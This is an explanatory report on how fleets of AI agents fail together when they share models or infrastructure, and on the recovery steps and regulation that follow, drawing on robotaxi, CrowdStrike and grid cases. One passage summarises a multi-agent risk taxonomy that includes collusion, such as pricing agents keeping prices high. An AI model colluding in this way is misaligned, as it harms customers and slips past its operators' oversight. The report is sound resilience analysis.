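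That calculation applies to agents that vote on the same decision. In a fleet, each agent acts on its own, so diversity has a different effect. If 1,000 agents all use one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them. Dividing them equally among four unrelated models limits the damage from one fault to 250 agents, but makes it about four times as likely that some model is faulty at any given time. The average number of affected agents stays the same. Diversity is most valuable where one large failure is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size. For example, a few stalled robotaxis are a nuisance, but hundreds can block ambulances.

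### Shared wrong answers and shared outages

None of these studies of language models measured outages, and Ron and colleagues say their experiment did not test whether several versions would help during a network failure. Wrong answers depend mostly on how a model was built, while outages depend on where and how it runs. In all seven of the OpenAI incidents from 2026, the fault was outside the models.

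| | Same hosting | Separate hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared errors and shared outages | Shared errors, mostly separate outages |
| Different models | Fewer shared errors, shared outages | Fewer shared errors, mostly separate outages |

An operator can therefore guard against either shared outages or shared wrong answers and mistakenly believe it has guarded against both. Two companies that host the same openly available model on their own computers may rarely be down together, but their agents will tend to fail on the same questions. Two very different models in one cloud region can correct some of each other's mistakes, but both become unavailable if the region goes down. The two kinds of correlation overlap when one company both makes and hosts several models, but a measure of those models' shared wrong answers is still a poor guide to their shared downtime.

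The common-cause model can also describe outages, with a different value of $\beta$. Even a small value matters, as the example of 1,000 agents showed. Estimating $\beta$ for outages requires the dates and causes of past outages and a list of the suppliers that the providers share, and test scores include none of this information.

Outages are easier to notice than shared wrong answers. If one of three agents stops responding, the other two can carry on or call for help. But if all three give the same wrong answer, the system proceeds because they agree.

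## What determines how quickly a system of agents recovers?

When every agent gives the same wrong answer, recovery can't start because no one knows anything is wrong. Noticing the fault is the first of six steps. Operators then contain the damage, the agents enter a fallback mode, engineers repair the fault, the agents restart in stages, and someone clears the backlog. The order can vary. For example, a driverless car that loses its connection may stop before its operator knows about the fault.

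### The six steps

A central service can speed up every step, but it may also be the part that has failed.

| Step | What a central service makes easier | What its loss makes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | Comparing reports from many agents | Seeing the whole pattern from one place |
| Containing it | Pausing a fleet or withdrawing an update | Stopping agents remotely |
| Entering a fallback mode | Choosing stopping places that keep roads open | Any instruction not already stored in the agent |
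| Repairing | Sending one correction to every agent | Repairing agents remotely |
| Restarting in stages | Setting the order and pace | Holding some agents back until others are running |
| Clearing the backlog | Ranking the waiting work and dropping what is out of date | Working from one common queue |

The time to full recovery also depends on how much manual work each agent needs. Suppose engineers repair the shared fault in time $S$, after which $N$ agents each need $h$ hours of a technician's time. With $m$ technicians working at once, the last agent returns after about

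$$S+\frac{Nh}{m}.$$

If the shared repair takes one hour and 1,000 agents then restart on their own, all of them are running again after an hour. If each agent instead needs half an hour from one of 20 technicians, the last returns after 26 hours. Finishing the shared repair in ten minutes would shorten that recovery by only 50 minutes. Michigan's traffic signals had this weakness, because a technician had to visit each cabinet to reset its safety unit.

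### A safe stop for one car

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, its fallback mode usually ends in a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown and failure of the driving system among the possible reasons for stopping. ISO (2024), the international standards body, distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. Its standard sets test procedures for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, so a car could pass both tests and end up stopped in traffic.

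Standards writers have disagreed about how good a self-driving car's stopping place has to be. Stanford CIS (2022), from the university's Center for Internet and Society, distinguished between "attainable" and "expected" conditions. The attainable condition is the best the car can reach given the limits of its driving software, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition ignores the software's limits. If a road has an empty shoulder but the software cannot steer onto it, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. J3016, the engineering body SAE's standard for levels of driving automation, used the attainable version at the time, which gave worse software an easier standard to meet.

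Smith, the law professor who wrote about Waymo's jams, has pressed SAE for years to set a minimum. He argues that if a car would pause in an active lane where a human driver would not, it may belong in level 3 of automation instead of level 4. Level 4 cars handle their own fallback, but level 3 cars rely on a person to take over, and a robotaxi has no such person in it.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". In April, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that a draft would require companies to report a car that failed to reach this condition when necessary, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. In a separate proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation*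 (2026) said that driverless features must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the fallback requirements changed again before adoption, so the final text may differ on these points.

Even a strict rule about where each car stops can fail when many cars in a fleet stop at once, because they need the same spaces. Suppose a district has 40 free kerb spaces and one robotaxi breaks down there every ten minutes. If a crew removes each car within half an hour, broken-down cars occupy about three spaces at a time. If 100 cars lose their connection in the same minute, the first 40 fill the kerb spaces and the other 60 stop in traffic lanes. With ten crews and half an hour per car, clearing the lanes takes three hours, assuming the crews can get through, and ambulances and buses have to use the same streets during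 that time.

A dispatcher who could still reach the cars could send them to different streets. In Wuhan, the cars probably lost their link to Baidu's servers, so dispatchers may not have been able to do this. A company could prepare for a lost connection by storing different stopping areas in different cars and having each car keep clear of intersections and fire stations. The cars would then spread out on their own, though the stored plan might not account for a closed road or a crowd.

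### One faulty update and millions of repairs

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Its Falcon sensor, a program installed on each computer, looks for signs of an attack using detection rules sent from CrowdStrike's servers. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert* (2024), the faulty file dated from 04:09 UTC and the corrected one from 05:27, so the company replaced it within 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

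CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to one part of its software that expected 21 pieces of information about an event when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the sensor never read that position and the tests passed. One of the new rules required a specific value there, which made the sensor try to read past the end of its list. Because the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer.

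Replacing the file protected computers that came online later but did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor starts before most other software, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Someone had to repair by hand any machine that did not stay on long enough to download the correction. If half of the 8.5 million machines needed ten minutes each, the repairs would take about 700,000 hours, or nearly 9,000 technicians working eight hours a day for ten days. The customers' own staff could do much of this work in parallel, but a company with hundreds of computers in locked rooms or remote sites would take far longer than an office with a technician on site.

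CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, and that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The 99% figure includes sensors that never crashed, so it overstates how fully the affected machines had recovered. If a quarter of the sensors had crashed, for example, an overall shortfall of 1% would mean that 4% of those were still offline.

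Afterwards, CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing new rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines and checking the results before sending each rule to more machines or withdrawing it. If the faulty file had gone to only 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have needed repair.

Unlike a staged release, a local rollback does not rely on someone at the centre noticing the problem. A computer could keep the previous version of each file and return to it if it crashed soon after loading a new one. It could then recover without a connection or a technician, but an attacker who could cause crashes might use the same feature to restore an older, less secure version. Operators who send new instructions or settings to a fleet of agents face much the same choice.

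### Restarting a power grid

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting power to more than 50 million people. A 49-member expert panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributed the collapse to many interacting factors that made voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect in a cascade.

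Generators can help keep a grid's voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. When the voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to protect themselves and stopped absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect, so protecting each generator made conditions worse for the rest. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed because their protection settings were wrong.

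Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on manually. According to the media briefing slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), only about 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The grid's automatic defences cut off some customers, as designed. But these defences were meant mainly to handle a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency of the current, and they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

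Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls, so they cannot restart when the grid has no power. Operators therefore begin with black-start plants, which need no outside power. In Spain these were hydroelectric stations. Each black-start plant first supplies a small area, called an island, where operators must balance generation and demand. They then synchronise neighbouring islands and join them. A neighbouring grid that still has power can also help.

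Spain and Portugal used both methods. The collapse and full restoration times below match the final report, as described in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Most of the steps between them come from a preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), and the number of islands comes from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | The first large group of generators disconnects, near Granada |
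| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the grid collapses |
| 12:44 | A line from France brings power back into Spain |
| 13:04 | The connection from Morocco returns |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants start after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal returns |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
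| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection, and restoring both transmission grids took more than 15 hours. Customers in some places waited longer. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m., three hours after power had reached its last substation.

Attempts to restart from local plants failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. France could help because its grid had disconnected from Spain's within seconds of the trouble. The first line between the two countries was back in service 11 minutes after the collapse. A useful link between neighbours therefore has to disconnect quickly enough to stop a failure from spreading and reconnect safely when one of them needs help.

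Operators reconnect customers in stages because demand can jump when power returns. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) calls this effect cold load pickup. For example, if 1,000 refrigerators each run a third of the time, about 333 are normally running at once. After a long blackout they are all warm, so all 1,000 run together and use three times as much power. An operator who planned for the usual demand could overload the restored section of the grid and cause a second blackout.

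Independent restarts also caused trouble. Operators could not control some renewable generators, which made it hard to keep the islands stable, and they could not monitor many small solar installations. The panel recommended clear rules for when such equipment may reconnect. In any distributed restart, units that each return as soon as conditions look normal can together disturb a system that has only just recovered.

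Restoring power also depended on people being able to talk to each other. The transmission operators' phones kept working, but voice systems failed at some distribution companies and power plants. The panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup communication that does not rely on public networks, and realistic black-start tests every three years. Several plants that operators had counted on did not start when needed, so a planned backup is weak evidence that recovery will be quick. Even so, heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* noted that the recovery was considered a masterstroke for an outage of that size.

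### Resuming interrupted work

A software agent can usually restart without a technician, but it needs a record of where it stopped. An agent can save its state at intervals, including its instructions, its results so far and the steps it has left. After an interruption, it loads the last saved state and repeats only the work done since that save.

Saving more often costs time, and saving less often means repeating more work. If each save takes time $s$, interruptions come once in time $M$ on average, and the agent saves once in time $T$, the share of time lost is about

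$$\frac{s}{T}+\frac{T}{2M}.$$

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the time spent repeating work after interruptions, which averages half an interval per interruption. The total is lowest when $T=\sqrt{2sM}$. If a save takes one second and interruptions come every 100 hours, the best interval is about 14 minutes, and the agent loses about 0.24% of its time.

This calculation covers only work that is harmless to repeat. If the invoice assistant pays a bill and loses its connection before recording the payment, its last saved state still lists the bill as unpaid, so it may pay again. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference number and save it before sending the payment. If the assistant repeats the request, the bank recognises the number and does not pay twice. The bank's system has to support this, because the assistant cannot prevent the second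 payment by saving more information.

When an agent cannot finish a job, its operator may need to undo the completed part. Databases can often cancel an unfinished set of changes automatically, which is called rollback. Actions in the outside world need a second action to offset them, such as refunding a payment or cancelling a booking. Some cannot be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read. A sensible design therefore leaves irreversible steps until last and checks beforehand that the services they need are working.

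Undoing the effects of a false statement is harder because other agents may have built on it. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim, even if the agent never repeats it. For instance, if one agent names the wrong version of a software library, another may write code that works only with that version, and a search for the original sentence would miss the code. Their checker therefore records which claims came from which others, so it can trace an error through later work.

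The tests of this checker measured how well it contained an error, not how long a team takes to recover once an error has spread. A record of this kind should shorten recovery because the operator could undo only the affected work, but the record has to exist before the error appears.

### Retries and circuit breakers

Restarted agents can overload a service that has just returned. Limiting the number of retries reduces the total load, but the retries can still arrive all at once. If 1,000 agents lose the same service in the same second and each waits exactly 30 seconds, all 1,000 requests arrive together. If each agent instead picks a random wait of up to 60 seconds, the average wait is still 30 seconds, but only about 17 requests arrive each second. Engineers often also double the average wait after each failure, so agents send requests less and less often during a long outage.

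A circuit breaker automatically cuts off requests to a failing service. It normally lets requests through and counts failures. After a set number, it opens and rejects new requests immediately, without contacting the service. After a pause, it lets one trial request through. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the breaker stays open for another pause.

Suppose 1,000 agents each wait ten seconds for an answer and then immediately try again. A service that is down receives 100 requests a second from them. If each agent has its own circuit breaker and sends one trial request a minute, the service receives about 17 a second. A single breaker shared by all the agents would send only one request a minute, and it would detect the failure sooner because it would receive every agent's results. But the shared breaker would be a new single point of failure, because if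 it opened by mistake it would cut off all 1,000 agents.

The number of failures that opens a breaker also matters. Suppose a breaker opens after five failures in a row, and failures are independent. A service that fails half of its requests opens the breaker after about 62 requests on average. One that fails a fifth of them opens it after about 3,900, so agents may keep sending requests to a partly broken service for a long time. A lower limit would open the breaker sooner but would also cut off a healthy service more often. Counting failures this way doesn't detect wrong answers that arrive on time, whatever the limit.

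Circuit breakers help most against metastable failure, the self-sustaining overload that probably prolonged Amazon's 2025 outage, because they reduce incoming requests without waiting for an engineer. They do not make the service faster to repair.

### Backup providers

An agent with a second model provider can keep working while the first is down, but the benefit depends on how independent their outages are. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that disables both, such as a shared cloud region or login service, the agent is without a model for about 53 minutes a year. The backup still prevents 90% of the downtime, but the remaining downtime is about 100 times as long as it would be if the outages were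 independent.

Operators can miss a shared dependency because it may lie outside both providers. An agent might reach two models through the same gateway, or store the credentials for both in one login service. The only reliable check is to cut off the first provider and see whether the agent continues. This test can also show whether the second model follows the same instructions and can read the saved state, which may depend on features that only the first model has.

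Testing one agent is a poor way to predict what happens when many switch providers at once. Suppose a backup provider can process 1,000 requests a second and already receives 700. If another provider fails and its customers send 600 more a second, the backup can accept only half of them. It can still serve all the urgent requests if they make up no more than half of the new ones and customers have labelled them in advance. Without labels, the backup may accept a request from an assistant sorting old emails while one handling a medical appointment waits. Reserving capacity for each customer would avoid this, but it means paying for computers that are idle on most days.

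Switching back to the original provider needs the same care. If every agent switches back as soon as one trial request succeeds, the newly repaired service immediately receives its full load plus any backlog. An orchestrator could move a tenth of the agents at a time and pause whenever errors increase. Agents that decide independently can approximate this by each waiting a random time before switching back, though none can tell whether the others should wait longer.

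## Who is responsible for dependencies that no single operator controls?

An operator that tests switching its agents to a backup provider learns whether its own agents can cope, but not what other operators' agents will do during a real outage. Suppose a backup provider has room for 300 more requests a second, and three operators each plan to send it 200 in an emergency. Each operator's test succeeds, but when their usual provider fails, all three switch at once and overload the backup. None of them could have found the problem alone, because each knows only its own plan. The backup provider knows its current load but may not know which operators plan to rely on it in an emergency.

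Someone would have to collect all the plans to predict the overload. After the robotaxi outages, governments focused on the companies that run the fleets. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK have also gained powers over the technology suppliers that many companies share.

### China's permit freeze and review

On 14 April 2026, two weeks after Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, three Chinese ministries told local authorities to inspect their driverless-vehicle programmes and correct any problems. According to CGTN (2026), they also called for closer supervision throughout testing and better emergency response. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the ministries planned safety assessments at national, local and company level.

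Unnamed sources made the freeze on permits public. It barred companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to new cities, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, and Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported in May that they had added hundreds of cars that year. Some of those cars may have received permits before the freeze.

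A freeze like this stops fleets from growing while officials investigate, which limits how large the next failure can be. It doesn't change the services that cars already on the road depend on. If a rival's fleet had the same weakness as Baidu's, it could have kept running.

The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, which announced on 21 July that it could begin road tests in Shenzhen, as Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) reported. Officials may have privately told other operators what caused the Wuhan outage, but without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the review addressed the cause.

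China then published its first mandatory safety standard for driverless vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires a vehicle to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). It also specifies when and how a vehicle must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Outside organisations will check vehicles in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. TechNode (2026) reported that the standard also covers remote assistance, so it applies to at least one service that a fleet shares.

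These checks concern a manufacturer and its vehicles. Bamboo Works, a business news site, argued that one broken robotaxi is a product problem, while a hundred stopped in traffic are closer to an infrastructure problem. Testing for the infrastructure problem would mean cutting off a shared service and observing how the whole fleet responds, but no such test appears in the published summaries of the standard.

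### San Francisco's hearing and California's rules

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, San Francisco officials told Waymo that the city was not responsible for removing its stalled cars. Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relied too much on emergency crews, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. A fire department official said that even when firefighters reach Waymo's remote staff, the staff sometimes cannot move the car, so the firefighters have to. KQED reported that city leaders complained this turned emergency workers into "default roadside assistance".

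Emergency crews moved only two cars by hand during the December blackout, far fewer than Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved. The city's objection still matters because emergency crews are most likely to encounter a stalled car on the way to an urgent call. If a company saves money by keeping few recovery staff and a fire engine is delayed as a result, the harm falls on other people.

The city had little power to change this, since state agencies regulate driverless cars in California. Its fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their notices of areas to avoid, but Waymo's representative would not commit to it at the hearing. Eight weeks later, the state required something similar in rules that partly implement a 2024 state law. The California DMV announced the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks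 and Transit* (2026).

| Problem during the blackout | What California now requires | What the requirement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline | A response to emergency crews within 30 seconds | How soon the car moves |
| Cars blocked emergency crews | An instruction to the fleet to leave a closed area within two minutes of an official's message | What happens to cars that have lost their connection |
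| Crews had to move cars by hand | Access to a manual override, and updated training | Whether crews have time to move many cars |
| Waymo at first withheld its count of stalls | Reports of vehicles that become immobilised | Shared dependencies that have not yet failed |

The 30-second rule looks achievable. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo over about ten hours, so a few people assigned only to that line could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly. Keeping these staff separate from those who help the cars would also prevent a surge in one kind of request from delaying the other.

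The two-minute deadline is harder to rely on. It applies to the company's instruction, and the cars then need time to drive out through traffic. The instruction also travels over a mobile network that a disaster or a crowd may overload. A car could store a rule for leaving an area when it loses contact, but it would not know which streets officials had just closed.

These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, manual overrides reportedly failed during the traffic jam after the holiday fireworks. One night is not enough to judge the rules, but the failure suggests regulators should test overrides in crowded streets, not just confirm that cars have them.

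The same regulations address some risks before a failure. To get a permit, a company must now submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that covers at least 14 safety topics, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The department judges whether the safety case is good enough. It can also keep a company's cars out of certain areas and weather, or limit its fleet size, which directly reduces how many cars one failure can stop. But each safety case comes from a single manufacturer, so two companies could both describe the same mobile network as their backup without either knowing that the other relies on it.

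### Technology suppliers in finance

Banks have a similar problem because many of them use the same few cloud companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Each company must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and have a plan for leaving any supplier whose service supports an important function.

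Each register shows one company's dependencies, but supervisors can combine thousands of them to find the suppliers whose failure would affect the most companies, which no bank could do alone. The registers would not fully solve the problem of the three companies and their backup provider, because they list contracts but not how much work each company would move in an emergency. Supervisors could still use them to identify whom to ask for that information.

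The UK's critical third parties regime, also in force since January 2025, lets the Treasury designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators then supervise the supplier's services to financial companies.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects critical suppliers | The three EU financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
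| Suppliers selected | 19 in the first list, November 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| What financial companies must test | Important systems every year, plus simulated attacks at least every three years for companies that supervisors select | Whether they can keep important services running in severe but plausible scenarios |
| What critical suppliers must do | Answer questions, accept inspections and respond to recommendations | Test themselves against severe scenarios and rehearse their incident plans with some of their customers |

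The first EU list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If a supplier refuses to provide information or accept an inspection, an overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses. A supplier may decline to follow the overseer's recommendations for reducing risk if it explains why, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial companies suspend their use of the service.

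AI model providers fall partly within these rules. DORA defines technology services broadly enough to cover a model that a bank uses over the internet, so the bank must include that contract in its register and its risk management. Direct EU oversight applies only to suppliers on the critical list. The first list included cloud companies that host AI models, but no company whose main business is AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Oversight could therefore cover the computers that run a bank's agent without covering the company that trained its model or that company's login service. A login service can fail while the model keeps working, as OpenAI's did on 21 July 2026.

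The British law lets the Treasury designate any kind of supplier, so it could designate a model provider. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for designating no suppliers in the regime's first year and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

Both systems allow some testing across companies. Under DORA, several financial companies that share a supplier can take part in one simulated attack on it, which is called pooled testing. The British rehearsals bring a supplier together with a sample of its customers. These exercises reflect the shared risk better than separate tests do, but a simulated attack would still not show what happens when a thousand customers switch to the same backup. To test that, customers would have to move real or simulated traffic at the same time, and stop quickly if the backup could not keep up.

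The financial rules also don't extend beyond finance. A robotaxi company or a factory with an invoice assistant may use the same cloud region as a bank, and would benefit if financial supervisors made that region more resilient. But those supervisors choose critical suppliers by their importance to financial companies, so a supplier whose failure would stop half the country's delivery robots but no banks would not qualify.

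### Methods for groups of agents

Researchers have proposed ways for organisations to examine risks that arise between agents when no regulator requires them to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when they should not, as when pricing agents keep prices high. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including hidden information, network structure and feedback between agents that adapt to one another.

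It mainly recommends that developers stop testing AI systems only in isolation. It also recommends collaboration between fields and research on mitigation. Robotaxis that block one another fit its idea of miscoordination well, but a cloud outage fits less well because it can simultaneously stop agents that have never exchanged a message. An organisation that used only this taxonomy might examine every conversation between its agents but overlook the server they all depend on.

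The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, offered more practical instructions in the 2025 guide that introduced the warning about collections of safe agents. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes. Two of them, monoculture collapse and conformity bias, concern agents that share weaknesses and agents that reinforce one another's errors. For each failure mode, an organisation should gather several kinds of evidence:

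- simulations of the agents working together
- records of how they behave in use
- comparisons with a suitable baseline, such as the process they replace
- red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make the system fail

Testing should proceed in stages, starting where mistakes would do little harm. A firm could first test the invoice assistant on invented bills, then let it propose payments for a person to make, and only later let it pay small bills itself. The guide recommends several methods because each can mislead. A simulation may leave out the situation that causes trouble, and records of normal use may contain no serious failures.

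The guide assumes that one organisation controls every agent. The same institute dropped that assumption in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for Australia's industry department. The report divides deployments by how much common governance the agents have.

| Setting | Example | Who can act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
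| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's internal claims process | The organisation itself |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Agents trading on a shared marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, and the group through its rules |
| No central authority | Agents dealing with strangers on the open internet | Often no one alone |

An organisation first decides which setting it is in. It then chooses controls to prevent a failure, controls to limit the damage, and ways to check that both work. The report lists controls but prescribes none, on the grounds that the right choice depends on the stakes and the cost. It also identifies who can apply each control, which is its most useful addition for shared dependencies. For example, if only a marketplace's owner can pause all trading, a company should find out before joining how to reach that owner at night.

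The three settings describe relations between agents, so they can understate how much those agents depend on suppliers. An insurer's claims process belongs in the first row even if its model provider also serves thousands of other firms. The insurer can pause or replace any of its agents, but it cannot fix a failure at the provider. A careful user of the framework would therefore classify each outside service separately from the agents that use it.

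There has been little opportunity to try any of these methods on large groups of connected agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in 2025 that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in insurance, finance and online retail, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely built systems of deliberately connected agents, with coding tools the main exception. Researchers have tried some individual techniques, such as red teaming in the experiments that planted a false claim among agents. But those experiments used small teams of agents in a laboratory and provide no evidence that an organisation following a whole framework has fewer failures.

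### Common reporting and common weaknesses

Incident reports can reveal a dependency that no operator knew it shared. Suppose 20 companies each have five one-hour outages a year, at random times. For two particular companies, the expected number of overlapping outages in a year is

$$5\times 5\times\frac{2}{8{,}760}\approx 0.006,$$

because two one-hour outages overlap if they start within an hour of each other and a year has 8,760 hours. That is one accidental overlap in about 175 years. There are 190 possible pairs among the 20 companies, so a supervisor who compared all their records would expect about one accidental overlap a year. Three companies would be down at the same moment by chance only about once in 180 years. If that happened twice in one year, the supervisor would have good reason to look for a common supplier.

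A company with only its own records would see five outages whether or not they had a shared cause. Real outages are more frequent at busy times, so more would overlap by chance than in this example, but the comparison would still be informative. For the comparison to work, companies must record times in the same way and report small outages as well as famous ones. DORA requires financial companies to report major technology incidents and give first notice within 24 hours of learning of one. California's new reports of immobilised cars could serve the same purpose for robotaxis if they include exact times and causes.

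Companies have reasons to resist reporting. Reports take staff time during an emergency, and Covington notes that California's requirements overlap with federal and local ones. Waymo called its count of stalls a trade secret. A single report accepted by several agencies would reduce the work, and a supervisor could publish the cause of an outage without revealing the design of a company's whole system.

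Common technical standards are a more difficult case, because a flaw in a standard can reach everyone who follows it. The maker of Michigan's signal controllers responded to criticism of its security by pointing out that it had followed the industry standard. A standard or a regulator's rule can also recreate the monoculture problem by making separate systems react alike. China's rules define when a vehicle must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. If every company programmed the same trigger, such as losing connection for a certain number of seconds, cars from rival fleets could all stop during one network fault. If companies chose their own triggers, their cars might stop at different times or keep moving.

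Regulators can avoid some of this by specifying a result and leaving the method open. For example, a rule could require a disconnected car to get clear of an intersection and let each company decide how. Such a rule is harder to check than a fixed trigger, because an inspector has to test the car in many situations. For messages between companies, though, a common standard is worth its risk, because two systems cannot exchange an emergency notice unless they agree on its format.

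Systems built for oversight can become coordination infrastructure themselves. Under California's rules, an official's message can clear every company's cars from an area. This is valuable at a fire, but a mistaken message would also affect every company, whereas a mistake in one company's map would affect only its own fleet. Reid and colleagues say that other controls for agents depend on identity registries and shared logs. If agents had to consult one registry before dealing with each other, its failure could stop them all. Keeping copies under separate management would reduce that risk. Letting agents rely on a recent answer for a limited time would also help, though the answer could become outdated during that time.

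Concentrated oversight may also encourage concentration among suppliers. A bank might choose a cloud company that regulators inspect over a smaller one that they do not, which would increase the dependence that led to the inspections. British rules forbid a designated supplier from suggesting that its designation is an endorsement, but a bank might still prefer that supplier. This may be the right choice for the bank, since an inspected supplier may well be more reliable. A supervisor would have to weigh that gain against the larger number of banks that would fail together if the supplier did.
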